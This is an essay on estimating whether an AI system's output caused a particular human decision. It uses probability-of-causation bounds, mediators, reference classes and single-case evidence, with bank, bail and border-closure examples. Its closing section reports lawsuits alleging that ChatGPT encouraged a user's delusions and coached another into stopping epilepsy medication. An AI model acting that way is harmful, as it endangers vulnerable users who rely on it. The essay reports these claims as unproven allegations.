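A trial lets a bank predict what will happen if it shows its loan officers an AI system's output. An applicant, or a court hearing a claim over a chatbot's advice, usually asks whether the output caused a particular past decision. The statistician Philip Dawid calls the bank's question one about the effects of causes, and the applicant's or court's question one about the causes of effects. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2018) traces the distinction to John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1843 that the effects of causes are "far more accessible to our study."

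In their example, 30% of headaches went away within half an hour with aspirin and 12% without it. Someone with a headache needs only those two rates to decide whether to take an aspirin, but she can't tell from them afterwards whether the aspirin cured her.

### Why two exact rates are not enough

Suppose the bank runs a trial so large that chance no longer matters. Officers approve 60% of applications when they see the output and 40% when the bank hides it. Let 1 stand for approval and 0 for rejection. For an application that an officer approved after seeing the output, the probability of causation is

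PC = P(D(0) = 0 | output shown, D(1) = 1).

This is the probability that she would have rejected the application if the bank had hidden the output. To calculate it, we need to know how often the two potential decisions differ within the same case. Let x be the number of applications in every 100 that officers would approve only if they saw the output.

| | Would approve if shown | Would reject if shown | Total |
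|---|---|---|---|
| Would approve if hidden | 60 − x | x − 20 | 40 |
| Would reject if hidden | x | 60 − x | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The trial gives the totals but not x, because nobody observes both potential decisions in the same case. More applications would make the totals more precise but would not help determine x.

However, no cell can be negative, so x must be between 20 and 60, and the probability of causation, x/60, must be between one third and 1. If x is 20, the output turned 20 rejections into approvals and changed nothing else. If x is 60, it reversed every decision, which is hard to believe but fits the same totals.

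In general, let a be the approval rate when the output is shown and b the rate when it is hidden. The risk ratio, RR, is a/b, and the bounds are

max(0, 1 − 1/RR) ≤ PC ≤ min(1, (1 − b)/a).

The lower bound holds because approvals that depended on the output must make up at least a − b of all cases, and therefore at least (a − b)/a, or 1 − 1/RR, of the approvals. The upper bound holds because the output cannot turn more rejections into approvals than there would have been rejections without it.

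In the earlier example of a trial with 200 defendants, the judge detained 50 of the 100 defendants in each group, with and without the output. The average effect is therefore zero, but even if we treat those rates as exact, the probability that the output caused a particular detention could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

The upper bound is more useful when a decision is common. In Dane County, the commissioner's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases where he saw it and 69.9% of cases where it was hidden. If he saw a recommendation and his decision matched it, the probability that he would have decided differently without seeing it is between about 7% and 40%. Both bounds are estimates, and allowing for chance, the lower one could be anywhere from about 2% to 12%.

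### The rule that the risk must double

In civil cases, courts often ask whether causation is more likely than not. If the risk ratio is above 2, the lower bound on the probability of causation is above one half, so the answer is yes. Some people also assume the converse, that causation is improbable whenever the risk ratio is below 2.

A low risk ratio means only that the trial has not shown causation to be probable. It does not show that causation is improbable, as Dawid, Musio and Fienberg point out. The bank's risk ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, but the probability that the output caused a given approval could be anything from one third to 1. In Dane County, causation of a given agreement does appear improbable, but this is because of the upper bound of 40%, not the risk ratio.

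The risk ratio also doesn't measure how many decisions an output changes. In *Individual Causation with Biased Data*, Musio and Dawid (2023) consider a 20-year-old man deciding whether to get a COVID-19 vaccine. His chance of developing myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, within 28 days of vaccination is about 3 in 10,000. But if another man his age has developed myocarditis after getting the vaccine, Musio and Dawid estimate a probability of at least 97% that the vaccine caused it. Likewise, an alert that makes doctors order a rare test in 1% of cases instead of 0.1% changes few decisions, but it probably caused most of the tests that followed it.

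### Ruling out effects in the opposite direction

The monotonicity assumption, which McLaughlin and Spiess use for recommendations, is that seeing the output never makes an officer reject an application she would otherwise have approved. If it holds, the cell x − 20 is zero, so x is 20 and the range for the probability of causation narrows to a single figure, one third.

Assuming that the output never prevented an approval (monotonicity) gives the lowest possible probability of causation. The trial fixes the net gain at 20 approvals, so for every approval the output prevented, it must have caused an extra one elsewhere. Ruling out prevented approvals therefore rules out these extra ones too. Since the probability of causation equals its lower bound under monotonicity, the doubling rule then works in both directions.

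Even a perfect trial cannot confirm this assumption. Chaoge, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes*, consider it restrictive when individuals differ a lot. One of their alternatives, which is also untestable but easier to believe, assumes only that the two potential outcomes are positively related. For the bank, this means that applications that officers would approve without the output are at least as likely as the others to be approved with it. At least 60% of those 40 applications, or 24, would then be approved with or without the output. So x is at most 36, and the probability of causation is between 33% and 60%.

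Chaoge and colleagues also extend the bounds to decisions that vary in degree. Suppose a judge sets bail of at least $1,000 in 30% of cases when she sees a score. Without the score, she sets at least $1,000 in 18% of cases and at least $500 in 24%. For a defendant whose bail was at least $1,000 after she saw the score, the probability that it would have been below $500 without the score is at least 1 − 24/30, or 20%. If the score never lowers bail, the probability is at most 1 − 18/30, or 40%. Monotonicity still leaves a range of 20% to 40% because it gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

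### Using facts about the case

A researcher can also narrow the bounds by comparing the decision only with similar cases, such as those where the system made the same recommendation. Silent running records the recommendation even when the judge doesn't see it. In the trial with 200 defendants, the judge detained 41 of the 50 people recommended for detention when she saw the output, and 35 of 50 when she did not. For someone she detained after seeing that recommendation, the bounds on the probability that the output caused the detention narrow from 0–100% to about 15–37%.

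She also detained 9 of the 50 people whom the system recommended releasing when she saw the output, compared with 15 of 50 when she did not. For any one of those 9, the probability that the output caused the detention could still be anywhere from 0 to 1. If we assume monotonicity, which here means that a recommendation to release never causes a detention, that probability is 0. The assumption is easier to defend when cases are split by recommendation, because everyone in a group has the same one.

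The bounds narrow less with the real records from Dane County. Among all cases in which the printout was shown, the probability that it caused a given cash bail order is between 2% and 100%. If the printout recommended cash bail, the lower bound rises to 16%, but the upper bound is still 100%.

Knowing how a trait changes a treatment's effect can help show whether the treatment caused a particular outcome, even if nobody recorded the trait in that case. Dawid, Murtas and Musio (2018), in *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*, describe a drug that raises the death rate from 12% to 30%, so the probability that it caused a given death among those who took it is at least 60%. Suppose half the population has a certain trait. Among people with the trait, 60% die if they take the drug and none die if they don't. Among people without it, none die if they take the drug and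 24% die if they don't. Anyone who took the drug and died must have had the trait and would have survived without the drug, so the probability that the drug caused the death is 100%.

This example works so well because the drug harms one group and protects the other. Most facts separate cases less cleanly, and matching on each extra fact leaves fewer comparable cases in a real trial.

### Following the steps in between

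Investigators often look for a trail between a cause and its effect, but such a trail doesn't prove that an AI system's output caused a decision. A loan officer might open the output, copy a reason from it into her notes and then approve an application she would have approved anyway.

Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, calculated how much such a trail of recorded steps can add. They assumed that the cause acts only through those steps and that nothing else affects both a step and what comes before or after it. Under these assumptions, the probability that the first event caused the last is the product of the probabilities that each event caused the next.

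Suppose seeing the output raises the chance that an officer writes a favorable note from 28% to 72%, and a favorable note raises the chance of approval from 28% to 72%. These steps produce the bank's approval rates of 60% with the output and 40% without it. If the officer saw the output, wrote a favorable note and approved the application, each link has a probability of causation of at least 62%. Multiplying the two gives a lower bound of 38% on the probability that the output caused the approval, compared with 33% when the note isn't observed. If the same overall effect were divided into an unlimited number of equally strong steps, all observed, the lower bound would rise only to 45%.

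Which step the investigator checks also matters. Dawid and colleagues imagine a row of 121 dominoes in which the first and last have fallen, and each falling domino almost always knocks over the next. The probability that the first caused the last to fall is at least 46%. Finding that the middle domino fell raises this lower bound to just over 50%, while finding that the second fell barely changes it, because the second was almost certain to fall.

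The most informative steps are those that can happen only if the output is shown and that always lead to the decision. Suppose officers can open a report only if the bank shows it. When the bank does, one third of officers open it, and all of them approve the application. The others approve 40% of the time, so the overall approval rates are again 60% and 40%. If an officer opened the report and approved, the probability of causation is exactly 60%, because she would have approved 40% of those applications anyway. No trail consistent with the bank's two rates could give a higher lower bound.

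A missing step can be much more decisive. If the output works only when an officer opens it, and the log shows that she never did, it cannot have caused her approval. This conclusion holds even if officers choose which reports to open according to how promising the application is, whereas the 60% figure is valid only if they don't. Logging who opens an output takes little effort and can rule out influence in many individual cases.

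Sometimes the intermediate step is recorded in the trial but not in the case under investigation. Dawid, Murtas and Musio show that the lower bound then stays the same, but the upper bound can fall. In an example with the same death rates of 30% and 12%, knowing how the drug acts through an intermediate condition narrows the range from 60–100% to 60–76%.

It may also be unclear whether the officer saw the output. The probability that it caused her decision is then the probability that she saw it, given what she decided, multiplied by the probability of causation for cases where she did. If the bank showed the output in half of all cases, 60% of approvals came from cases where it was shown. For an approval with no record of whether the output was shown, the probability that it caused the approval is therefore between 20% and 60%.

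### Combining a trial with free choice

The bounds so far assume that a coin toss decided whether the officer saw the output. If she chose to open it, her choice may be related to what she would have decided without it, and the bounds can be badly wrong. Musio and Dawid give an example in which one trait affects both whether people are exposed to a cause and how they respond to it. Ignoring the trait gives a probability of causation between 0 and 47%, but the correct range is 71% to 100%.

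The computer scientist Judea Pearl and his colleagues use such choices as additional information. Suppose the bank also has records from a period when officers could choose whether to open the output. For every 100 applications, they opened it for 50 and approved 35 of those. They approved 25 of the other 50, making 60 approvals in total.

According to the trial, officers would have approved 40 of these 100 applications if the bank had hidden every output. They approved 25 without opening the output and would have approved those anyway, so the other 15 must be among the 50 applications where they opened it. Officers actually approved 35 of those 50, so at least 20 of the 35 approvals, or 57%, depended on the output. The trial alone gave a lower bound of 33%, but for officers who were assigned to see the output rather than choosing to open it.

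Mueller and Pearl (2021), in *Personalized Decision Making*, show how much this method can reveal. In their invented trial, a drug raises survival from 21% to 49% among both men and women. Outside the trial, 70% of each sex choose to take it. Among men, the survival rate is 70% both for those who take the drug and for those who don't. Men who avoid it and survive therefore make up 21% of all men (70% of 30%). Since only 21% of men would survive if nobody took the drug, none of those who chose it would have survived without it. It therefore saved the 49% of men who took it and lived. By the same reasoning, it would have killed the 21% who avoided it and lived.

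Of the women who take the drug, 27% survive, compared with 70% of those who avoid it. Combined with the trial, these figures imply that the drug saves 28% of women and kills none. The trial alone would have given no reason to treat men and women differently. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that their figures happen to give exact answers and that combined data usually give only a range.

The method assumes that people respond the same way whether they choose a treatment or a researcher assigns it. Mueller and Pearl describe such a response as "purely biological," but a loan officer's response is not. She may become more cautious if the bank withholds an output she wanted to read, whereas an officer who chose not to open it has no reason to. The 57% could then be too high or too low. The bank could check the assumption by asking officers whether they want the output, then tossing a coin to decide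 who gets it. If the assumption holds, officers who did not want the output and did not get it should approve loans about as often as those who were free to open it and chose not to.

### Dawid's doubts and Pearl's reply

Dawid thinks we should avoid counterfactuals when studying the effects of causes, because two ordinary probabilities are enough to guide a decision. He accepts that we need counterfactuals to study the causes of effects, but doubts that counterfactual questions always have a definite answer. To ask what would have happened without the output, we have to imagine another world and decide what it shares with ours. Dawid and Musio call this choice "a matter of imagination rather than science."

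Dawid, Musio and Fienberg give the example of American states that sued tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers. If the companies had warned the public earlier, people might have smoked less, lived longer and cost the health services more. The states' claim makes sense only if we compare the smokers with imagined people who were healthier but died at the same age. The three report that courts have usually refused to let the companies dispute this comparison, which makes the choice of comparison partly a matter of policy.

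The same problem arises with a loan officer whose decisions depend partly on her mood. Suppose her applications are all alike and her mood is a random number from 0 to 100. She approves an application if the number is below 60 when she sees the output, and below 40 when she does not. If we assume her mood would have been the same without the output, then the output caused only the approvals she gave when her mood was between 40 and 60, which is one third of them. If we instead draw a new random mood for the case without the output, she would have rejected any given application with probability 60%. Both answers are consistent with the trial's results.

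In a comment on a paper by Dawid, Pearl (2000) argued that counterfactuals have empirical content and that scientific laws depend on them. A law is useful because it also holds in situations nobody has observed. For example, an engineer who knows how a beam bends can work out how it would have bent under a load that nobody placed on it. Pearl's argument works for beams, but nobody knows a comparable law for the decisions of loan officers.

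Pearl is also more optimistic about what data can achieve, arguing in *Causes of Effects and Effects of Causes* (2015) that combining experiments with ordinary records can sometimes give bounds narrow enough to meet legal standards of causation. Dawid, Faigman and Fienberg (2015) responded in *On the Causes of Effects*, comparing the two approaches and discussing the practical difficulties for trial courts. The two sides define the probability of causation in essentially the same way but need different information to bound it. Dawid and his co-authors need to know enough about a person that her choice to take a treatment reveals nothing more about how she would respond. Pearl's method does not need this, but it requires a second set of data from people who chose as she did.

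A researcher can report bounds for one decision in a randomized trial without deciding what the imagined world should share with ours. The two answers for the loan officer, 33% and 60%, both lie within the original range of 33% to 100%. To give a single figure, the researcher must decide whether her mood stays the same in the imagined world, and that can't be determined from any trial.

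## Decisions that have no comparable series

The bank needed two approval rates, one with the output and one without it, to put bounds on the probability that an output caused one loan approval. Some decisions have no such rates. Suppose a disease is spreading abroad and a prime minister has one night to decide whether to close the border. She reads an AI system's assessment, which recommends closing it, and she does. Afterwards, people want to know whether she would have closed the border without the assessment.

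We know that D(1) is 1, because she closed the border after reading the assessment. We don't know D(0), the decision she would have made without it, and we have no other cases from which to estimate it. The probability of causation could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1.

### Which decisions are comparable

A researcher could borrow rates from similar decisions, but the answer would depend on which decisions were chosen. Suppose 9 of 10 neighboring governments closed their borders that week without any AI assessment. This suggests that the prime minister would have closed hers anyway. But if she had kept the border open in four of the five outbreaks before she had the AI system, her own record suggests that she would have kept it open again. Both records are accurate, and the researcher has no neutral way to choose between them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

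Matching on more facts doesn't solve the problem, because each added condition removes cases. If the researcher looks only at leaders who faced the same disease with an election six months away, and keeps adding conditions, soon the only case left is the decision she is trying to explain.

The choice of comparison matters even when there is plenty of data. Dawid and colleagues discuss the French diabetes drug benfluorex, which two studies linked to heart valve disease. One study compared 27 patients who had the disease with 54 people who did not, and found an adjusted odds ratio of 17.1. The other used the records of more than a million diabetic patients and found a risk ratio of 3.1. For a rare disease the two measures are nearly the same, so we can put either into the formula 1 − 1/RR. If a woman took the drug and fell ill, the probability that the drug caused her illness is at least 94%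 according to the first study and at least 68% according to the second. A court that only needs to know whether causation is more likely than not could accept either figure, but for the border closure, the choice of comparison could reverse the answer.

### A coin toss with one observation

Suppose the government had agreed to toss a coin in the next crisis to decide whether the prime minister would see the assessment. The coin lands on "show," and she closes the border as recommended. Under the sharp null hypothesis, she would have closed it however the coin landed. The coin had a 50% chance of landing on "show," so the p-value is 0.5, and a single fair toss can never give a smaller one.

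The officials could get a smaller p-value by lowering the chance that she sees the assessment. If they roll a 20-sided die and show her the assessment only on a 20, then a 20 followed by a closure has a p-value of 0.05. This is significant by the usual standard, but it is no evidence that the assessment changed her decision. The table gives the chance of that result for each way she might behave.

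| What the prime minister would do | Chance that the test rejects the sharp null |
|---|---|
| Close the border only if she sees the assessment | 5% |
| Close it either way | 5% |
| Keep it open either way | 0% |

The test can reject the hypothesis that the assessment had no influence on the prime minister only when the die lands on 20, which happens one time in 20 whether or not the assessment influenced her. The officials would detect a real influence at least as often if they ignored her decision and reported an influence whenever they rolled a 20.

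### Whether anyone can test such a claim

Dawid and colleagues treat the probability of causation as one person's subjective probability, given everything that person knows about the case. Two careful investigators could therefore arrive at different probabilities without either making a mistake. This position is not quite as strong as the conclusion some people draw, that claims about an output's influence on a single decision are untestable without a series to stand in for D(0).

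Even so, historians and juries often reach conclusions about single events from the traces those events leave. Political scientists call a systematic version of this process tracing. Its defenders argue that an investigator who has a prime minister's emails, drafts and phone records doesn't need a comparable case to work out what caused the prime minister's decision.

Evidence from within a case can sometimes refute a claim of influence, so the strict view goes too far. If the prime minister signed the order at 11:00 and nobody opened the assessment until 11:30, the assessment did not cause the closure. Evidence in favor of influence is much harder to find, so the skeptics' doubts are more reasonable there.

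### A figure in the decision memo

Suppose the assessment estimated that the disease would reach 41,300 people in the country within a month. The figure also appears in the memo that explains the prime minister's decision, but in no other surviving document. An investigator judges that the figure would appear in the memo with probability 0.6 if the prime minister's office had used the assessment, and with probability 0.05 if it had not. The second probability is above zero because another team might have made the same calculation and recorded it in a document that is now lost.

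Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the discovery by the ratio of these two probabilities:

odds after = odds before × (0.6 / 0.05) = odds before × 12.

If the investigator began with even odds that the office had used the assessment, the odds are now 12 to 1, or a probability of about 92%. If she began at 1 to 4, they are now 3 to 1. If she had searched the memo and not found the figure, even odds would have fallen to about 0.42 to 1 (0.4/0.95).

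The 0.6 and the 0.05 are judgments, because she has no series of memos to estimate them from. If a health agency had been circulating similar estimates that evening, she might have to raise the 0.05 to 0.2, and even odds would then rise only to 3 to 1. She also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the prime minister repeated the figure in a speech that her staff copied from the memo, the speech adds almost no evidence.

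The figure is good evidence that the office used the assessment, but it is much weaker evidence that the assessment changed the decision. The staff might have looked for numbers to justify a closure that the prime minister had already settled on. Suppose the investigator began with a 50% probability that the office did not use the assessment, a 30% probability that it used the assessment but would have closed the border anyway, and a 20% probability that the assessment changed the decision. The figure is equally likely to appear in the last two situations, so finding it gives these results:

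| | Before finding the figure | After finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Office did not use the assessment | 50% | 8% |
| Office used it but would have made the same decision | 30% | 55% |
| Office used it and it changed the decision | 20% | 37% |

Even a video of the prime minister reading the assessment aloud could raise the last figure only to 40%, because the odds that the assessment made a difference, if the office used it, are still 2 to 3. To change those odds, the investigator needs evidence about what the prime minister would have done without the assessment.

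### Drafts, timing and testimony

An earlier draft can provide this evidence. Suppose that at 8:00 that evening, before the assessment arrived, the prime minister had approved a statement saying the border would stay open. If the investigator thinks such a draft is five times as likely when the assessment changed the decision as when it did not, the probability that it changed the decision rises from 37% to about 75%. A draft order to close the border, approved at the same hour, would be strong evidence that the assessment did not change the decision.

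Drafts also change for other reasons. If a hospital reported the country's first deaths at 9:00 and the assessment arrived at 9:30, the new order might be a response to the deaths. The evidence is stronger when less time passes between the two versions and when somebody has logged everything that reached the prime minister in between.

A government can plan for this by having the prime minister write down her decision before she opens the assessment, then decide again straight after reading it. This applies Holland's light-switch reasoning to a single case, with the usual weaknesses of asking twice. To check whether she would change her mind without any advice, she could spend 20 minutes rereading the ordinary papers and record her decision again before opening the assessment. If she chose "open" both times and then "close" after reading the assessment, the change would be hard to explain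 by anything else. For a decision that happens only once, this is probably the best evidence available.

The prime minister's testimony is useful for establishing what she read and whom she called, but it is less reliable on what she would have done without the system's output. She has a reason to blame the system if the closure goes badly and to present the decision as her own idea if it goes well. Investigators should therefore ask her before anyone knows the outcome, though even then she may be honestly mistaken about what she would have done.

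### Rerunning the model, but not the person

An AI system's output is easier to reproduce than a human decision. An investigator could give the system the same inputs 100 times and count its recommendations. If it recommends closing the border 98 times, the advice the prime minister received was typical. If it does so only 55 times, she could easily have received the opposite advice, and it makes sense to ask what she would have done then. Rerunning the system can't settle that, because it reproduces only the output.

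The model that produced the output may also no longer be available. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so ordinary users can no longer rerun old conversations with it there. An organization that expects questions about its decisions should save the model version, its settings, and anything the system stored about the user.

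The investigator could also simulate the person, by asking a language model to play the prime minister. Suppose the simulated prime minister closes the border in 700 of 1,000 runs with the assessment and 400 of 1,000 without it. Chance accounts for only a few points of that 30-point gap, but this precision is misleading because all 2,000 runs are observations of the language model rather than the prime minister. More runs would not correct an error in the imitation, and a model that imitates people's answers well can still be poor at predicting causal effects. Researchers can check simulated survey participants against experiments with real ones, but no such experiment is possible for this prime minister's decision that night.

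Before a crisis, a government could rehearse the decision with people by asking 40 teams of officials to work through an imaginary outbreak and giving an AI assessment to 20 of them, chosen at random. Suppose 16 of those 20 teams close the border, compared with 8 of the other 20. If we treat these rates of 80% and 40% as exact, then for a team that received the assessment and closed the border, the probability that the assessment caused the closure is between 50% and 75%. Applying those bounds to the prime minister assumes that the teams are a suitable reference class for her, though unlike her, they know that voters will never hear about their decision. Still, the teams all faced the same question and only the assessment was varied, at random, which isn't true of a comparison between neighboring governments.

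### Splitting one decision into many

Some large decisions contain smaller ones that repeat. The prime minister closes the border once, but she may review the closure every morning. If a coin toss each day decides whether she sees an updated assessment, a month provides 30 tosses instead of one.

Even a few tosses can make a test possible. Suppose there are five reviews, and she follows the system's recommendation whenever she sees it and does the opposite whenever she doesn't. Under the sharp null hypothesis, the chance that all five tosses would match her decisions in this way is 1/32, or about 0.03. If the outputs determined all five decisions, the test would reject the sharp null every time, whereas the test with the 20-sided die rejected it only 5% of the time.

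The randomization test would work equally well if the five decisions were as different as a border closure, a bank rescue and three unrelated emergencies. A government could learn that AI assessments had changed at least one of its decisions. It would not learn which one, and it would need comparable decisions to estimate how large the effect usually is.

Splitting the decision into daily reviews also changes the question from whether the first assessment led the prime minister to close the border to whether updates affect how long it stays closed. Leaders often defend what they have already done, so an update might have little effect even if the first assessment had a large one. Monday's update may also affect her decision on Tuesday, even if the coin toss means she gets no update that day.

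### When something else would have been enough

Suppose the foreign minister also phoned that night to urge a closure, and either the call or the assessment would have persuaded the prime minister by itself. Philosophers call this overdetermination. She would still have closed the border if she had received only one of them, so by the definition of influence used so far, neither influenced her decision. Yet with neither, she would have left the border open.

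Theories of actual causation try to identify which events caused an outcome, even if the outcome would have happened without some of them. According to one such theory, a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. The assessment and the prime minister's authority to close the border were enough together, but her authority alone was not. The assessment therefore counts as a cause, and so does the call.

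Judea Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern use equations instead. Let A be 1 if the assessment recommends closing the border, C be 1 if the foreign minister urges it, and D be 1 if the prime minister does it. In this example,

D = max(A, C).

If we change only A, the assessment, to 0, D is still 1. Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions let us also set C to 0 while we test A. D then depends on A, so A is a cause. Halpern's later definition lets us hold other variables only at the values they actually had. Under that definition, A and C together are a cause, and each alone is only part of it.

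The definitions agree more when one influence arrives first. Suppose the prime minister read the assessment and signed the order to close the border an hour before the foreign minister called. Without the assessment, the prime minister would have closed the border after the call instead. But if we hold fixed that no call had come when she signed, removing the assessment leaves the border open, so the assessment is an actual cause and the call is not.

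These definitions help us describe a case, but to apply any of them we must already know how the prime minister would have responded to each combination of advice, which is what we are trying to find out. An overdetermined assessment doesn't change what a government does, which is what matters when deciding whether governments should have AI assessments. Someone assigning blame may still reasonably care that the assessment played a part.

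### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Courts already face claims about single events that followed an AI system's outputs. Several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with its chatbot, ChatGPT, contributed to a relative's death. As of November 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a chatbot caused any of these deaths.

In an American civil case, the plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened "but for" that conduct, which is the comparison between D(1) and D(0). In California, where many of the suits are pending, the test is whether the conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. This normally includes the but-for test, except when two independent causes would each have been enough. The plaintiff must also show proximate cause, meaning that the connection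 is close enough to justify holding the defendant responsible. A defendant may argue that someone's later choice, including the user's own, broke that connection. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that causation will be the deciding issue in the negligence and wrongful death claims, and that the outcomes will depend heavily on the facts of each case.

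One of the suits concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. His estate sued in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions over months of conversation and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes the complaint's claim that the deaths "would not have occurred but for Mr. Soelberg's 'relationship' with ChatGPT." The complaint therefore makes an allegation about D(0) in the form the law requires.

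The executor of his mother's estate had already sued in a California state court, and OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss the federal case or put it on hold. Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue in the federal one (Daily Journal, 2026). The federal case can proceed, but he made no finding on whether ChatGPT caused either death.

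Seeborg wrote that whether the chatbot encouraged delusions in a way that caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused the son's suicide. A jury could find that the conversations caused one death and not the other, even though the outputs were the same.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that the company distributed a defective product and failed to warn parents about known dangers. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI claims in its filing that his own misuse of the chatbot "caused or contributed to" the harm. The company also claims he told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it and that people he had turned to for help had ignored him.

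The claim about earlier suicidal thoughts concerns what might have happened without ChatGPT. If it is true, it is more plausible that the person would have died without the chatbot, but this doesn't settle the matter, since a person already at risk may also be easier to influence. The claim about misuse mainly concerns who was responsible. It could succeed even if the conversations contributed to the death, because a product can contribute to harm when someone uses it in a way its maker prohibits.

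The answer also depends on what would have taken ChatGPT's place. In the Soelberg complaint's "but for" sentence, the alternative is no relationship with ChatGPT at all. But the estate also claims that the design was defective and the warnings inadequate, and the natural comparison for those claims is a safer chatbot or the same chatbot with a better warning. The answers can differ because a person in crisis might have died if he had never used a chatbot, but lived if the chatbot had ended the conversation and directed him to help.

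Chat logs give the courts a far more detailed record than most investigators of a past decision have. They can show what the chatbot wrote, when the user read it and how the user replied. But a long record makes it easy to find passages that support almost any account. In another suit against OpenAI, the parents of Bowen Wan say their daughter's activity reached 10,761 messages in one month, according to IBTimes UK. With that many messages, an alarming exchange might turn up even if the chatbot had made no difference, so finding one is weaker evidence of causation than it seems. OpenAI says the Raine complaint quotes selectively. Experts for both sides should work from the complete logs and decide what would count as evidence before reading them.

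Wan, who had epilepsy, died in February 2026, and her parents allege that ChatGPT coached her into giving up her medication. The case has two causal steps, the first from ChatGPT's advice to her stopping the drug and the second from stopping it to her death. Doctors can study whether stopping such a drug raises the risk of death, because many patients stop taking it for many reasons. There is no comparable series for testing whether Wan would have stopped without ChatGPT. The complaint says that she feared the drug was affecting her speech in job interviews, which might have led her to stop anyway. It also says that the chatbot at first recommended medical supervision but later devised a plan for her to stop, which no doctor had approved. The medical findings bear only on the second step. IBTimes UK notes that the allegations are unproven and that those findings do not establish that ChatGPT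 caused her death.

In the case of Mathias Habib, who died at 15, the argument relies partly on ruling out other causes. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports the family's claim that investigators identified long philosophical discussions with an AI system as a contributing factor. This is the family's account of the investigation, not a court's finding. Ruling out other causes makes ChatGPT a more likely one, but investigators can only rule out causes that would have left a trace.

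### What the courts have decided so far

The court documents so far concern procedure. The Superior Court's February 3 order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), groups the Raine suit, the suit by the executor for Soelberg's mother and other suits before one court, without deciding whether any of the claims are true. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists 12 cases and reports that five of the eight described in the plaintiffs' motion involve wrongful death claims.

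An earlier case, against Character Technologies, came closer to a decision. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of a mother's claims over her son's suicide go forward (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). At that stage, a judge asks whether the plaintiff would have a valid claim if her allegations were true. The case then settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, so nobody tested the evidence on causation.

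*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints on October 13 and 14, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They may be able to prove that without showing that ChatGPT caused any particular person's death.

Juries can find causation in one person's case without an experiment on that person. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) describes a California case in which a jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor. On June 9, 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict and wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff. Meta expects to win on appeal. Such a verdict means the jury found causation more likely than not on the evidence it heard, and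 another jury could weigh the same evidence differently.

Unlike the border closure, the chatbot cases involve many people having similar conversations with the same system. OpenAI could therefore randomly assign users to one of two safeguards, neither of which it knows to be better, and compare how often users show signs of crisis afterwards. Deaths are too rare for most such trials to measure, but the results could help establish whether a chatbot's design can cause this kind of harm. Without such evidence, a plaintiff would have to argue the point mainly from one person's history.
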